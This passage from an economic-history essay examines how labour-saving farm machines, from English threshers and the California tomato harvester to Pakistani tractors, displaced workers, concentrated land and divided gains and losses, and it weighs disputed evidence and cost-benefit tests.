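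By this method, one extra machine led to more than six extra riots. That seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3 riots, probably because the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. Each recorded machine therefore probably stands for several, and the soil evidence is a better guide to whether machines caused riots than to how many riots each machine caused.

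Direct evidence of lost work is more limited. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in 1834 at 7.6% where threshers had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their summary table gives an average of 12.8%, so the two lower figures probably measure how much unemployment rose from summer to winter. Either way, the figures are consistent with threshers taking away winter work, and summer unemployment did not differ between the two groups of places.

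Historians give several other causes. *The violent Captain Swing* describes protests over wages, church tithes and poor relief alongside the attacks on machines. The harvest had been bad, and there was news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth accept that many factors contributed, and they lacked the data to control for discontent with poor relief or for Irish immigration. Their results still make it hard to leave the machines out of the explanation. But riots are an imperfect measure of harm, because people can suffer a loss without rioting.

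The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, the shared land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Both results are simple correlations, but they are what one would expect if labourers with other ways to make a living were less likely to riot over machines. The riots may also have discouraged innovation. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas.

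### The cotton picker and the Great Migration

The best-known dispute over whether a machine displaced workers is about the mechanical cotton picker. About five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970, while machines took over the cotton harvest. In *The Promised Land* (1991), the journalist Nicholas Lemann described a Mississippi planter's 1944 test of the new pickers. A bale cost $5.26 to pick by machine and $39.41 by hand, and each machine did the work of 50 people. On this account, machines pushed workers off the land.

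The rival explanation is that better wages in the cities drew pickers away, and planters bought machines to replace them. Either process leaves fewer pickers, but machines lower pay by reducing the demand for pickers, while city jobs raise it by reducing the supply. Cotton pickers' pay rose sharply in the 1940s, and Black workers had been leaving in large numbers since the First World War, long before the machines were on sale.

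In 1986, Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated that higher wages outside farming explained about four-fifths of the decline in hand picking of cotton between 1930 and 1964, and cheaper machine picking about one-fifth. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the machine was the main cause of the migration. But it is an average over more than 30 years, and a family still picking cotton in the late 1950s could lose its living to a machine even if most of its neighbours had left by choice. Farm policy also pushed workers out. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted tenants.

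In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu use the Mississippi flood of 1927 to study the pull side. The flood drove many Black families out of the flooded counties, and they did not return. Over the following decades, landowners there invested more in machinery than landowners in similar counties nearby. The workers had left first, so the machines were a response to their absence. Hornbeck and Naidu also describe how landowners tried to stop Black workers from leaving, because they profited from cheap labour. The landowners evidently understood that workers' outside options mattered, and did what they could to keep those options poor.

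Mkondiwa, Khed and Krishna (2026), in *When technology restructures the fields*, attribute the rapid spread of labour-saving farm technology in South Asia partly to rising rural wages and seasonal shortages of workers. A machine bought for these reasons can still displace people, as the Telangana leaders discovered, because a shortage in the busiest weeks doesn't mean workers have other work.

### The end of the Bracero program

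From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero program brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work, more than 400,000 a year at its height. The government ended it partly to raise the pay of American farm workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. They found that farm wages rose no faster in the first group after the program ended.

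Their explanation is that farmers did without the missing workers instead of offering higher wages to attract new ones. Farmers adopted machines where they existed, as California's tomato growers did with the mechanical harvester, and otherwise grew less of the crop. The option to mechanize therefore limited how much pickers could gain from a labor shortage.

State averages may hide gains for particular crops or places. Some Californian grape pickers won a 40% raise in 1966, which would have been harder while growers could still hire braceros. But the study is strong evidence against expecting farm pay to rise generally when foreign workers are removed. The braceros lost access to American wages, but the study measures domestic workers' pay, so it leaves them out just as the farms' accounts leave out the pickers.

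### Long-run gains from Brazilian soy

The case for labour-saving technology is strongest over decades. No country has become rich while most of its people worked in low-productivity farming, and factories, hospitals and schools need workers who would otherwise be on farms. Paula Bustos, Bruno Caprettini and Jacopo Ponticelli found evidence of this shift away from farm work in Brazil, which legalized genetically engineered soybeans in 2003. The plants survive a common weedkiller, so farmers can spray weeds instead of ploughing them under, and need fewer workers per acre.

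In municipalities where soil and climate made the seeds more useful, farming employed fewer people per acre and manufacturing employment grew faster. The researchers contrasted this with a second maize harvest, which let farmers grow more on the same land but needed more labour. Where second harvests spread, people stayed in farming and industry grew more slowly.

Soy therefore seems to have helped industry because it displaced workers. This is a better outcome than Telangana's, at least in its first seasons, but the two studies measure different things. Bustos and colleagues compared municipalities, so they could not show whether the people who lost farm work got the factory jobs. An older labourer could have been permanently worse off even as industry in the same town grew.

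Brownstone cites similar long-run evidence for rice from Italy, where hand transplanting disappeared after the 1950s. That research suggests that rice-growing regions later had more women in paid work and in politics. Italy's transplanters were well organized, which may explain part of the difference. Even if the same eventually happens in Telangana, the women who lost earnings in 2023 would wait years for a benefit that might go to their daughters.

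### When displacement did the most harm

Machines did the most harm when they took a task from people who still depended on it. English labourers needed threshing work to get through the winter, and Telangana's transplanters earned their best pay in a few busy weeks. But many cotton pickers had already left for the cities by the time the machines arrived. Falling pay suggests that machines are pushing workers out, while rising pay suggests that workers are leaving for other jobs.

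Nearby jobs helped displaced workers only if they could take them. In 1830, a labourer near a manufacturing town could find work there instead. Bangladeshi men could work for themselves or go abroad, but women in the same villages mostly could not. A vendor that checked only the local unemployment rate could easily miss such differences, and would do better to ask what other paid work a picker could get during the weeks she usually picks.

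Land or a cow on the common gave a family something to live on when wages fell, and a landowning family might share in the savings from the machine. Planting more of the crop can also make up for some of the lost work, but rice farmers in Telangana had no spare land or water, so they could not plant more when a machine saved labour.

These conditions come from different countries and centuries, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. They still explain why the same machine could be nearly harmless to workers in one area and ruinous to those in a neighboring one.

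## Farm machines and the concentration of land

A person can also lose land because of a machine that somebody else bought, as the smallholders in the invented valley do. Critics of mechanization often treat three claims as one: that machines raise the size at which a farm is efficient, that they cause landowners to evict tenants, and that land concentration harms the people who remain. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the third.

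### Break-even acreage

A farmer who buys a machine pays for it whether she uses it on ten acres or a hundred. If it costs F a year, including interest and wear, and saves s in wages on each acre, it pays only on a farm larger than

A* = F / s acres.

Suppose a harvester costs $20,000 a year and saves $500 an acre, so the break-even size is 40 acres. A farm with 30 acres would lose $5,000 a year by buying one. If it also rented another 20 acres, it would gain $5,000 a year. Those 20 acres are worth $250 an acre more to this farm than to a smallholder who picks by hand, and the farm can use some of that money to outbid her for the lease. This advantage lasts until the farm has as much land as the harvester can cover in a season and needs a second one to expand further.

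In *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest* (1966), the economic historian Paul David applied this reasoning to the horse-drawn reaper, which cut grain that workers had previously cut by hand. He assumed that a reaper lasted ten years and that interest was 6%, charged on half the price because the machine steadily lost value. That makes F 13% of the price. Around 1850 a reaper cost as much as 97.6 days of a worker's wages, and it saved 0.273 of a day's work per acre, so

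A* = (0.13 × 97.6) / 0.273 = 46.5 acres.

By the middle of the decade, wages had risen faster than the price of reapers. A reaper then cost 73.8 days' wages, and the threshold fell to about 35 acres. Illinois farms grew roughly 25 to 30 acres of small grains on average, so the lower threshold made a reaper worth buying on many more of them. David thought this explained why farmers began buying reapers in large numbers only about 20 years after Cyrus McCormick patented his.

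Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that a farmer did not need his own reaper. Sales records listed neighbours who had bought one jointly, and other farmers hired a reaper for the harvest. Two farms with 25 acres of grain each would together have passed even David's higher threshold. Olmstead also thought that reapers wore out sooner than David had assumed. If they lasted only five years, the threshold around 1850 was 82 acres, and it is hard to explain who was buying reapers unless farmers shared them. He attributed more of the boom to improvements in the machines.

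The tomato harvester probably broke even on smaller farms than critics supposed. The machine cost about $25,000 in the 1960s (Science for the People, *No Hands Touch the Land*, 1978). Studies cited in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) put the saving, after the cost of the machine, at $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, or $108 to $149 an acre at 20 tons an acre. If the machine cost $6,000 a year and those studies spread that cost over 125 acres, a farm needed only 30 to 40 acres of tomatoes to break even.

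A grower with 45 acres could then have bought a harvester and come out slightly ahead, but she would have paid $133 an acre for it, while a grower with 125 acres paid $48. The inflation-adjusted price of canning tomatoes also fell by a fifth between 1964 and 1970. A small grower who could afford the machine at the old tomato price could lose money at the new one, so the break-even formula understates the pressure on small farms.

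### How many tomato growers California lost

California growers adopted the harvester within a few years. De la Peña (2013) reports about 60 machines in 1963 and more than 1,450 in 1968, when they picked 95% of the crop. Estimates of how many growers gave up vary widely. De Janvry, LeVeen and Runsten counted 1,072 growers in 1964 and 845 in 1975, a fall of 21% (*Mechanization in California Agriculture*, 1980). Small farmers and farm workers who sued the University of California for helping to develop the machine claimed that it had driven 3,500 growers out of business (*UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

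The larger figure probably comes from *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article that the lead plaintiff, the California Agrarian Action Project, wrote before it sued. The article said that 85% of the state's 4,000 growers went out of business within ten years, which would leave 600. Each count comes with an average acreage, and multiplying the two gives a total acreage that helps identify the years the count refers to.

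| Growers | Average acres | Growers × acres | Actual California acreage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,072 | 132 | 141,500 | 143,000 in 1964 |
| 845 | 354 | 299,100 | 299,200 in 1975 |
| 4,000 | 45 | 180,000 | 177,200 in 1962 |
| 600 | 350 | 210,000 | 218,900 in 1973 |

The close match suggests that the two starting figures are only about two years apart. It doesn't confirm the counts, because whoever calculated the averages probably divided the state's acreage by the number of growers. Machines picked 1.3% of the crop in 1962 and 3.5% in 1964. If the number of growers really fell from 4,000 to 1,072 between those years, hardly any of them could have left because of the harvester.

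More likely, at least one of the figures is wrong or covers a different group. Collins, Mueller and Birch (1959) noted in *Grower-Processor Integration* that nobody had published a count of canning-tomato growers. The 1954 farm census found 2,896 growers of tomatoes for all uses, including fresh sale, which is fewer than the lawsuit said the harvester had ruined. Collins and his colleagues sampled 746 canning growers, who averaged 91 acres in 1956. At that size, the 1962 crop would have needed about 1,950 growers. This estimate could be off if the sample was unusual, but the sample was large.

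The count of 1,072 may be too low. In Runsten and LeVeen's breakdown by acreage, 65% of the growers had under 100 acres. If growers in each size group were near the middle of its range, the 14 largest must have averaged about 2,600 acres each for the total to match the state's acreage. That is possible, but the survey may also have missed some small growers. The number of growers before the harvester was probably closer to 1,000 or 2,000 than to 4,000.

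Other accounts repeat the higher figures or give even higher ones. A UC Davis page reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business in five years and calls this 82%, though it is 89%. *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), from the Henry Ford museum in Michigan, also gives a fall of 82%, by 1971.

Even an accurate count would not show how many growers the machine pushed out. The fall from 1,072 to 845 is a net figure. Some of the 845 were probably new, since production moved south towards Fresno and some canners looked for large growers willing to buy machines. If 300 were new, 527 of the original growers had stopped growing tomatoes. But growers who stopped did not necessarily lose their farms. Collins and colleagues interviewed 116 growers, of whom only ten grew only tomatoes and nearly three-quarters rented all their tomato land, usually for a year at a time. Some who stopped could have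 gone back to barley or sugar beets.

The lawsuit also blamed the price of the machines, $175,000 each, but growers paid far less in the 1960s, when most of the change took place. Acreage doubled while the number of growers fell, so the harvester almost certainly helped to concentrate tomato growing, but the claim that 3,500 growers were ruined is not credible.

### Other reasons farms grow

California had very large farms long before it had harvesters. Runsten and LeVeen trace them to ranches that Mexican governments had granted before California became a state, many of which American speculators soon bought. They give these figures for the share of cropland on farms of 1,000 acres or more:

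| | 1900 | 1929 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50.8% | 29.0% | 55.4% |
| Iowa | 1.0% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| United States | 5.0% | 6.7% | 33.7% |

Iowa's farmers also mechanized, but few of them ended up with 1,000 acres. *A History of California Agriculture*, by Olmstead and Rhode, attributes much of California's development to aggressive government intervention in land, water, labour, markets and technology. Carter, Johnston and colleagues' study of farm size for the University of California (1980) has separate chapters on taxation, risk, marketing and government policy, as well as one on energy and mechanization.

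The national figures give more support to the view that machines made farms grow. The average American farm grew from 138 acres in 1910 to about 300 by 1960, while tractors replaced nearly all of some 24 million horses and mules. Batte and Johnson attribute about 70 years of growth in farm size largely to mechanization. But large farms also had the most reason to buy tractors, so a simple comparison of farms with and without them would exaggerate the effect. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) treated tractor adoption and farm size as influences on each other and found effects in both directions.

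Yoav Kislev and Willis Peterson, who also studied the cotton picker, argued in 1982 that rising wages outside farming could explain nearly all the growth in American farm size since 1930. A family keeps farming only if it can earn about as much as it would in town. If a farm makes $100 an acre and a town job pays $10,000, the family needs 100 acres. If the town job pays $20,000, the family needs 200 acres, and a tractor lets it work them without hiring anyone. On this account, farms grew because of better jobs elsewhere, and machines were the means.

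Farmers can therefore also gain by leaving. A farmer who sells 100 acres to a neighbour and takes a job at twice the income has not suffered a loss that anyone needs to remedy, even though land has become more concentrated. That is less likely to be true of a tenant, who has no land to sell, or of an older farmer whom no employer in town would hire.

Machines also seem to enlarge farms only up to a point. Johnson and Ruttan (1993), in *Why Are Farms So Small?*, point out that farms are still far smaller than industrial firms and that mechanization enlarged them less than it enlarged factories. The formula suggests that one reason is that once a farm is big enough to keep its machine busy all season, adding land no longer lowers the machine's cost per acre. But manufacturers can raise that farm size by making faster machines. The first tomato harvesters could cover about 100 acres in a season,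 and the harvesters of 2000 could cover 800.

### Hiring machines

Most of the world's farms are too small to justify buying a large machine. Sarah Lowder, Marco Sánchez and Raffaele Bertini estimated in 2021 that there were about 608 million farms, of which 84% were smaller than two hectares, or about five acres. These small farms covered about 12% of the world's farmland, while the largest 1% covered more than 70%. Many of the largest farms are dry pasture, so land is less unequally distributed by value than by area, but there is little doubt that the distribution is very uneven.

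In much of Asia, farming mechanized without most farms merging, because farmers could hire machines instead of owning them. South Asia had 0.2 tractors per 1,000 farm workers in 1960 and 21.9 by about 2009, yet the average Indian farm shrank by about half between 1970 and 2015 as families divided their land. Daum (2022), in *Agricultural mechanization and sustainable agrifood system transformation in the Global South*, explains that tractor counts understate mechanization in Asia because many farms use each tractor through hire services.

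An owner who can find K acres of work for a machine has to charge at least F/K an acre, plus the cost of fuel, a driver and travel. In the earlier example, the owner of a harvester that cost $20,000 a year and covered 100 acres would have to charge $200 an acre before those extra costs. A smallholder with five acres saves $500 an acre by using the harvester, so she could pay $300 an acre to hire it and still be better off, but she would need 40 acres to justify buying one.

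Hiring a machine works best for jobs that can wait. A mill can grind one farmer's grain this week and another's the next, but Daum notes that machines for planting and harvesting are harder to share because those jobs have to happen at a particular time. An owner is likely to harvest his own crop first and then serve the customers with the biggest fields. Chinese combine crews partly solved this problem by following the wheat as it ripens from south to north, which gives each machine months of work a year.

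California's tomato growers had some access to shared machines. Time's *Agriculture* described Bernell Harlan, a farmer in Woodland, as part owner of two harvesters that cost $22,000 each. By 1977 he was growing 800 acres of tomatoes and had five harvesters. Some canners also leased machines to their growers. But the state had more than 1,450 harvesters in 1968, probably more than one for each remaining grower, so sharing can't have been the usual arrangement. A public hire service might have kept more small growers in business if it could reach them while their tomatoes were ripe.

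Hire services do not help workers who lose their jobs to machines. The drum seeders in Telangana could be rented by the day, and the women who transplanted rice still earned less. A hire service can even displace more workers, because it makes machines affordable to many more farms. A government that subsidizes one to protect smallholders would therefore need a separate policy for labourers.

### Tractors and tenants in Pakistan

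The best-known evidence that machines can cause evictions comes from a World Bank study, John McInerney and Graham Donaldson's *The Consequences of Farm Tractors in Pakistan* (1975). In the late 1960s the Bank had financed loans for tractors, which went mostly to large landowners. McInerney and Donaldson surveyed about 200 farms that bought tractors and compared them before and after the purchase. The average farm grew from about 45 to 109 acres. Owners bought and rented more land and began farming some unused land, but they also took back fields they had been renting out, and about 4.5 tenants per farm lost their land. Labour per cultivated acre fell by about 40%.

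These landowners could farm more land without having to outbid anyone for it. A landlord with 100 acres might previously have farmed 45 himself, the most he could manage with oxen and hired men, and let the rest for a share of the crop. With a tractor, he could work all 100 acres and keep the whole crop. Ending a lease was his cheapest way to get enough land for the tractor to break even. Hans Binswanger's 1978 review, *The Economics of Tractors in South Asia*, found little evidence that tractors by themselves raised yields, so landowners may have gained largely from labour they no longer hired and crops they no longer shared.

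The study is strong evidence that landlords removed tenants from farms with new tractors, but weaker evidence of how many tenants would have stayed without the tractors, because it had no comparison group of similar farms without them. New varieties of wheat were spreading through Pakistan in the same years, and they made it more profitable for a landlord to farm his own land. Landlords who expected the government to strengthen tenants' rights also had a reason to evict tenants before that happened. The loans and an overvalued currency made imported tractors artificially cheap, so the results may not apply where farmers pay the full price.

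Credit and tenancy law could therefore have changed the outcome without a ban on tractors. The Bank could have lent to groups of smallholders or to tractor-hire services, or refused loans to landlords who evicted tenants. In the American South, payments to plant less cotton led landowners to evict tenants even before mechanical pickers were on sale. If a tenant has a secure lease, a landlord who buys a tractor can't evict her to get more land and has to find it some other way, perhaps by paying her to leave. Tractor-hire services don't replace that security, because landlords can also use them to farm without tenants.

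McInerney and Donaldson surveyed farms, so they could count the tenants who left but could not find out what happened to them. Some may have found better work in a growing economy, while others may have become labourers on the land they used to farm. A lender that judged its loans by the borrowers' profits would have recorded the evictions, if at all, as part of a successful expansion.

### Harm to those who remain

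Growers who survive mechanization gain land, but they also take on new risks. *Tomatoes, technology, and oligopsony* describes how the harvester replaced variable labour costs with fixed machine costs. A grower who expects a bad price can hire fewer pickers, but she still has to make her machine payments. Science for the People blamed this shift for chronic overproduction and reported that 1.8 million tons of tomatoes rotted in California's fields in 1976. Growers already had few buyers before the harvester. In 1956 the five largest canners in northern California contracted for almost two-fifths of the acreage.

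In the classic study of how large farms affect towns, the anthropologist Walter Goldschmidt compared Arvin and Dinuba, two towns in California's San Joaquin Valley, in the 1940s. The farms around them produced crops of similar total value, but the average farm had 497 acres near Arvin and 57 near Dinuba. Dinuba had 62 businesses to Arvin's 35, and it had more schools and parks. Its residents also had more say in local affairs because the town had its own elected government. About two-thirds of Arvin's workers were farm labourers, compared with fewer than a third of Dinuba's. Goldschmidt concluded that large farms had produced a poorer town with fewer independent people.

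Michael Hayes and Alan Olmstead replied in *Farm Size and Community Quality* (1984) that the towns were a poor match. Dinuba was older and had had more time to acquire schools and shops. Arvin was close to Bakersfield, a much larger town where its residents could shop, and the two areas had different soil and water. With only two towns, nobody can separate the effect of farm size from these other differences, so the criticism seems to rule out treating the comparison as proof.

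Later researchers have studied many more places. In 2008, Linda Lobao and Curtis Stofferahn reviewed 51 studies of industrialized farming and found that 57% reported largely harmful effects on communities and another 25% reported some harmful effects. These findings make Goldschmidt's conclusion more plausible, but the studies defined industrialized farming in different ways, and some looked at hired labour or corporate ownership instead of acreage.

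Mechanization makes it important to distinguish acreage from hired labour. Much of the difference between Arvin and Dinuba came from the low pay and insecure work of labourers on Arvin's large farms. But a large farm that harvests by machine may employ only a few drivers, at better wages. The people who remain could be better off on average than Arvin's residents were, even as the town loses the customers and pupils who kept its shops and schools open.

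## Adding up gains and losses: the tomato harvester

California's tomato harvester lowered growers' costs and took work away from pickers, so judging it requires comparing the gains with the losses. Economists usually ask whether the people who gain could afford to compensate the people who lose. Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler applied that test to the harvester in 1970, just after machines had taken over the harvest. Farm workers' groups and other economists spent the next fifteen years disputing which gains and losses to count.

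### The Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests

The older test comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Such a change is difficult to object to, but hardly any machine passes the test, because it fails if even one picker loses a day's pay. The test also protects whatever arrangement already exists, as Fuller, Eastman and Dewbre (1973) point out in *Marketing Efficiency and Equity*.

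Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the gainers could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. If a machine saves a farm $100 a week and costs a picker $60, the change passes because the farm could give the picker $60 and keep $40. It passes even if the farm keeps the whole $100. In practice, analysts add up everyone's gains and losses in dollars and check whether the total is positive.

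Fuller and colleagues worked through a case small enough to follow in full. Six cotton gins, which separate the fibre from the seed, served one area of eastern New Mexico. Research at the state university had found that a single gin could process the whole crop if farmers stored some of their cotton and the gin ran for a longer season. The research and the effort to publicize it cost $18,100. If the local farmers' cooperative ran the remaining gin, the yearly effects would be:

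| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Saving on storing and processing cotton | +$104,803 |
| Gin workers' lost wages | −$29,260 |
| Other gin owners' losses | −$29,500 |
| Net gain | +$46,043 |

The gross return on the research is the yearly saving divided by the cost of the research, or 579%. Compensating the losers in full would take 56% of the savings and leave a net return of 254%. Returns on research can be very high even when the losses are large, because research is cheap compared with an industry's yearly costs.

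### Schmitz and Seckler's calculation

For the harvester, Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, put the gross return on public and private research at about 1,000%. The method was the same:

gross return = S / C

net return = (S − L) / C

S is the growers' yearly saving, L is the workers' yearly loss and C is the total cost of the research. Growers saved $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after paying for the machine. That comes to $17 million to $24 million on the 1967 crop of 3.2 million tons, and $27 million to $37 million on the record 1968 crop of 4.9 million tons. A return of about 1,000% therefore implies that the research cost roughly $2 million to $4 million.

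Schmitz and Seckler concluded that the net return would still have been highly favorable if someone had compensated the pickers for their lost wages. With S at ten times C, losses to the pickers equal to nine-tenths of the savings would still have left a return of 100% a year.

Whether the losses were smaller than that depends on how many hours of work the machine replaced. An article in Choices (2012), a magazine for agricultural economists, says that the early machines carried 12 sorters and needed 2.9 hours of labour per ton, 60% less than picking by hand. The historian Wayne Rasmussen gave figures for 1965 that imply a smaller reduction, from about 5.3 hours to 2.8. Sorters earned $1.40 an hour that year, about 25 cents less than hand pickers, according to Science for the People. The workers' loss per ton would then be:

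| | Pay by hand | Pay by machine | Pay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Choices* hours | $11.96 | $4.06 | $7.90 |
| Rasmussen's hours | $8.67 | $3.97 | $4.70 |

Using Rasmussen's figures for labor hours, growers could have replaced all the pay workers lost and still kept $0.71 to $2.77 a ton. Replacing that pay would have cost growers more than they saved if the hours in *Choices* are used instead. Lost pay can exceed growers' savings because part of the money they stop paying in wages goes to the company that made the machine.

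If the workers could earn half the lost pay elsewhere, the growers could have compensated them on either set of hours. Later economists seem to have had this more favorable case in mind. In a 1979 survey of studies of agricultural research, Robert Evenson, Paul Waggoner and Vernon Ruttan listed the harvester's return as 37% to 46% a year without compensation, and 16% to 28% if compensation covered half of the lost earnings. These rates are much lower than 1,000% because they allow for the years between paying for the research and receiving the savings. They are still good returns, but compensating workers for only half their loss takes away a large part of them.

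### Would tomato growing have left California?

All of these figures compare the harvester with hand picking, as if hand picking would otherwise have continued. Runsten and LeVeen report that 50,000 people harvested California's canning tomatoes in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972. The difference, 32,000, is the number of picking jobs that farm workers' groups said the machine had eliminated. But braceros made up 80% to 90% of the workers at the peak of the harvest in the last years of the Bracero program, which ended in 1964. Most of those men would have lost their jobs in California's fields even without the harvester.

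Growers feared that tomato growing would move to Mexico. Del Monte and other canning companies had recently opened plants there, and Runsten and LeVeen take the threat seriously. White asparagus, another crop that depended on braceros, did disappear from California. If tomatoes would have gone the same way without the harvester, then the machine saved the jobs of the sorters, drivers and cannery workers who remained. It would also have kept farm jobs from appearing in rural Mexico, where many former braceros lived, so the former braceros could have lost by it even though Californian workers gained.

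The 1965 harvest gives some idea of how growers would have managed without braceros. Machines picked only a fifth of the crop. People picked the rest by hand, although some were Mexican contract workers whom the government had let in for one more season. Tomato workers' wages rose by 26%, acreage fell by 14% and the price growers received rose from $25.40 to $35.40 a ton. It seems that without machines the industry would have shrunk and its tomatoes would have cost more, at least at first. This fits evidence from other states, where farmers who lost braceros tended to mechanize or cut production. In the longer run, prices that high would have given canners a strong reason to buy from Mexico.

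Undocumented workers might also have replaced the braceros, as they did in other crops. Runsten and LeVeen think California's growers had not expected this when they chose machines. With a steady supply of such workers, growers could have kept hiring people to pick by hand for low pay, and the harvester would have displaced people nobody was counting.

Who lost therefore depends on what the harvester is compared with. If the comparison is hand picking at 1965 wages, the losers included settled workers who had just begun to earn more. Flavio Martinez, a former bracero who had immigrated legally in 1957, told Science for the People that he remembered the 1965 harvest with nostalgia. The piece rate had jumped after ten years at the same level. By 1969 machines were picking 98% of the crop.

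### Lost wages and new jobs

How much lost wages overstate the harm depends on what the pickers could earn elsewhere. Philip Martin and Candice Hall report in *Labor Displacement and Public Policy* that workers who lose a job often earn only 50% to 75% of their earlier earnings in the following year. That range is for displaced workers in general. Martin and Hall expect farm workers' losses to be limited when a single harvest is mechanized, because most farm workers have several sources of income.

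That was less true of people who depended on the tomato harvest. Martinez also thinned plants and picked apricots, prunes and walnuts, but he earned most of his annual income during the eight-week tomato harvest. Migrants, who travelled from south to north, also needed each harvest to begin as the last one ended. A gap of several weeks could leave them without the money to reach the next job.

Supporters of the harvester point to the work it created. UC Davis, where the machine was developed, says it cut harvesting costs by nearly half and so removed an obstacle to the industry's growth. California's tomato acreage grew, and the larger crop needed more people to plant, transport and can it. Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that the harvester created about as many jobs as it destroyed.

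Runsten and LeVeen thought it very unlikely that pickers moved into the new jobs, many of which were skilled and better paid than farm work. About 80% of the workers on the machines were women, who had replaced crews of men. They earned half as much as cannery workers did for the same sorting. The equal number of jobs gained and lost is good evidence that the harvester did not cause mass unemployment, but it does not measure what a particular picker lost.

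The total also depends on which states are counted. California grew about half of the country's canning tomatoes in the early 1960s and over 90% by 1980, so some of its new jobs replaced jobs in states such as Ohio and New Jersey.

### The dispute over the evidence

The farm workers who sued the University of California in 1979 charged that its mechanization research displaced workers, drove out small farmers, raised retail prices, made rural communities worse places to live and weakened unions. Philip Martin and Alan Olmstead reviewed these charges in *Science* in 1985 and found the evidence weak and inconsistent. Both worked at UC Davis, a campus of the university the workers were suing, but that is no reason to dismiss their figures.

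Martin (1985) summarized their case in *Western Farm Labor Issues*. Machines had displaced workers from some crops, but California's fruit and vegetable production had grown so much that average farm employment had stayed between 200,000 and 220,000 since 1960. The number of tomato farms had fallen faster before the harvester was introduced than afterward. Unions were weakening mainly because of undocumented immigration, and the ready supply of workers had slowed mechanization.

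These are good objections to the claim that machines were emptying California's fields of workers. But Martin also reports that hours of work had fallen by 30% while employment stayed level, so the average worker may have had less work. And growth in strawberries, which need a lot of hand labour, would help a tomato picker only if she could get to the strawberry fields at the right time of year.

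On displacement by the tomato harvester itself, Martin gives a harvest workforce of 44,000 in 1963 and about 8,000 in 1983. More than 85% of the first group were braceros, which leaves fewer than 6,600 other workers. Martin therefore suggests that the machine may have created jobs for Americans. Adding the 1972 figure changes the picture:

| | All harvest workers | Workers who were not braceros |
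|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 44,000 | under 6,600 |
| 1972 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 1983 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |

The first harvesters probably created work for people already living in the United States, some of whom were undocumented. A second machine then eliminated most of that work.

### The electronic sorter

In the mid-1970s, manufacturers began fitting harvesters with electric eyes that distinguished green tomatoes from ripe ones. The devices cost $50,000 or more. On the ranch where Martinez had worked for eight years, the sorting crew fell from 20 people to five, and in July 1977 the foreman told him there was no work. Science for the People reported that the eyes had replaced 5,000 sorters in the 1976 harvest, and that those who kept their jobs took a pay cut of 25 cents an hour. Growers still needed people at the end of the season because the eyes could not detect rotten tomatoes,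 but many migrants now had one or two weeks of work instead of eight.

Runsten and LeVeen estimated the eventual loss at 12,000 to 14,000 jobs and found no new jobs to offset it. The arguments used to defend the first harvester are weaker here. The braceros had been gone for a decade, so nobody could say the jobs were about to end anyway. Many of the people affected had settled in California, and sorting the fruit by machine did not create more cannery jobs.

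Runsten and LeVeen regard the sorter as the growers' answer to the United Farm Workers, whose strikes in 1974 won tomato workers another 50 cents an hour. The timing fits, but tomato wages had already risen by about 30% between 1972 and 1973, so even a grower who wasn't worried about unions would have had a good reason to buy a sorter.

Schmitz and Seckler could not have included the electronic sorter in their 1970 estimate of lost wages. The estimate covered the change from hand picking to machines that carried workers to sort the tomatoes, whose new jobs helped make the first machine easier to defend. An analyst who stops counting in 1972 would credit the harvester with 18,000 jobs, most of which disappeared within about ten years.

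### Who received the savings

Critics suspected that the canning companies had kept the savings. Science for the People calculated that a saving of $7.25 a ton should have made canned tomatoes 3% cheaper. Instead, their retail price had risen by 111% since 1964, compared with 76% for processed fruit and vegetables as a whole. In the 1970s, Heinz's profits doubled in five years and Del Monte's more than tripled.

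Comparing prices before and after the harvester cannot show its effect, because demand was changing too. Martin notes that Americans nearly doubled their consumption of processed tomatoes in the 1960s and 1970s, as pizza and pasta became popular. Prices could have risen sharply and still been 3% lower than they would have been without the machine.

In 1987, Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They assumed four different levels of labour cost for growers who carried on picking by hand. The gains from 1960 to 1977, in millions of dollars, were:

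| Labour costs without the harvester | Consumers | Growers | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they actually were | 297 | 70 | 70 |
| 30% higher | 444 | 109 | 108 |
| 60% higher | 579 | 146 | 146 |
| 100% higher | 733 | 197 | 197 |

Consumers received about two-thirds of the total in every case. Processors got a share because there were few of them, so they could pay growers less than the tomatoes were worth to the processors. Kim and colleagues estimated this gap at $19.70 per ton in 1977, when a ton sold for $32.06, but their formula assumes that processors made full use of their power over the price.

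The growers' share is the least certain. Kim and colleagues reused simulations by John Brandt and Ben French, who had found that growers lost $62 million in the first case, because a larger crop pushed down the price. The two results differ mainly because the researchers assumed different shapes for the supply curve at prices far below any that growers had faced.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they left out displaced workers. But in their table, the gains are largest where hand pickers would have been most expensive, which is also where the pickers had the most pay to lose. If the end of the Bracero program would have doubled labour costs, the harvester saved $1.1 billion, but the pickers also lost the chance of much higher pay. An analyst who assumes high wages to calculate the savings should use the same wages to calculate the losses.

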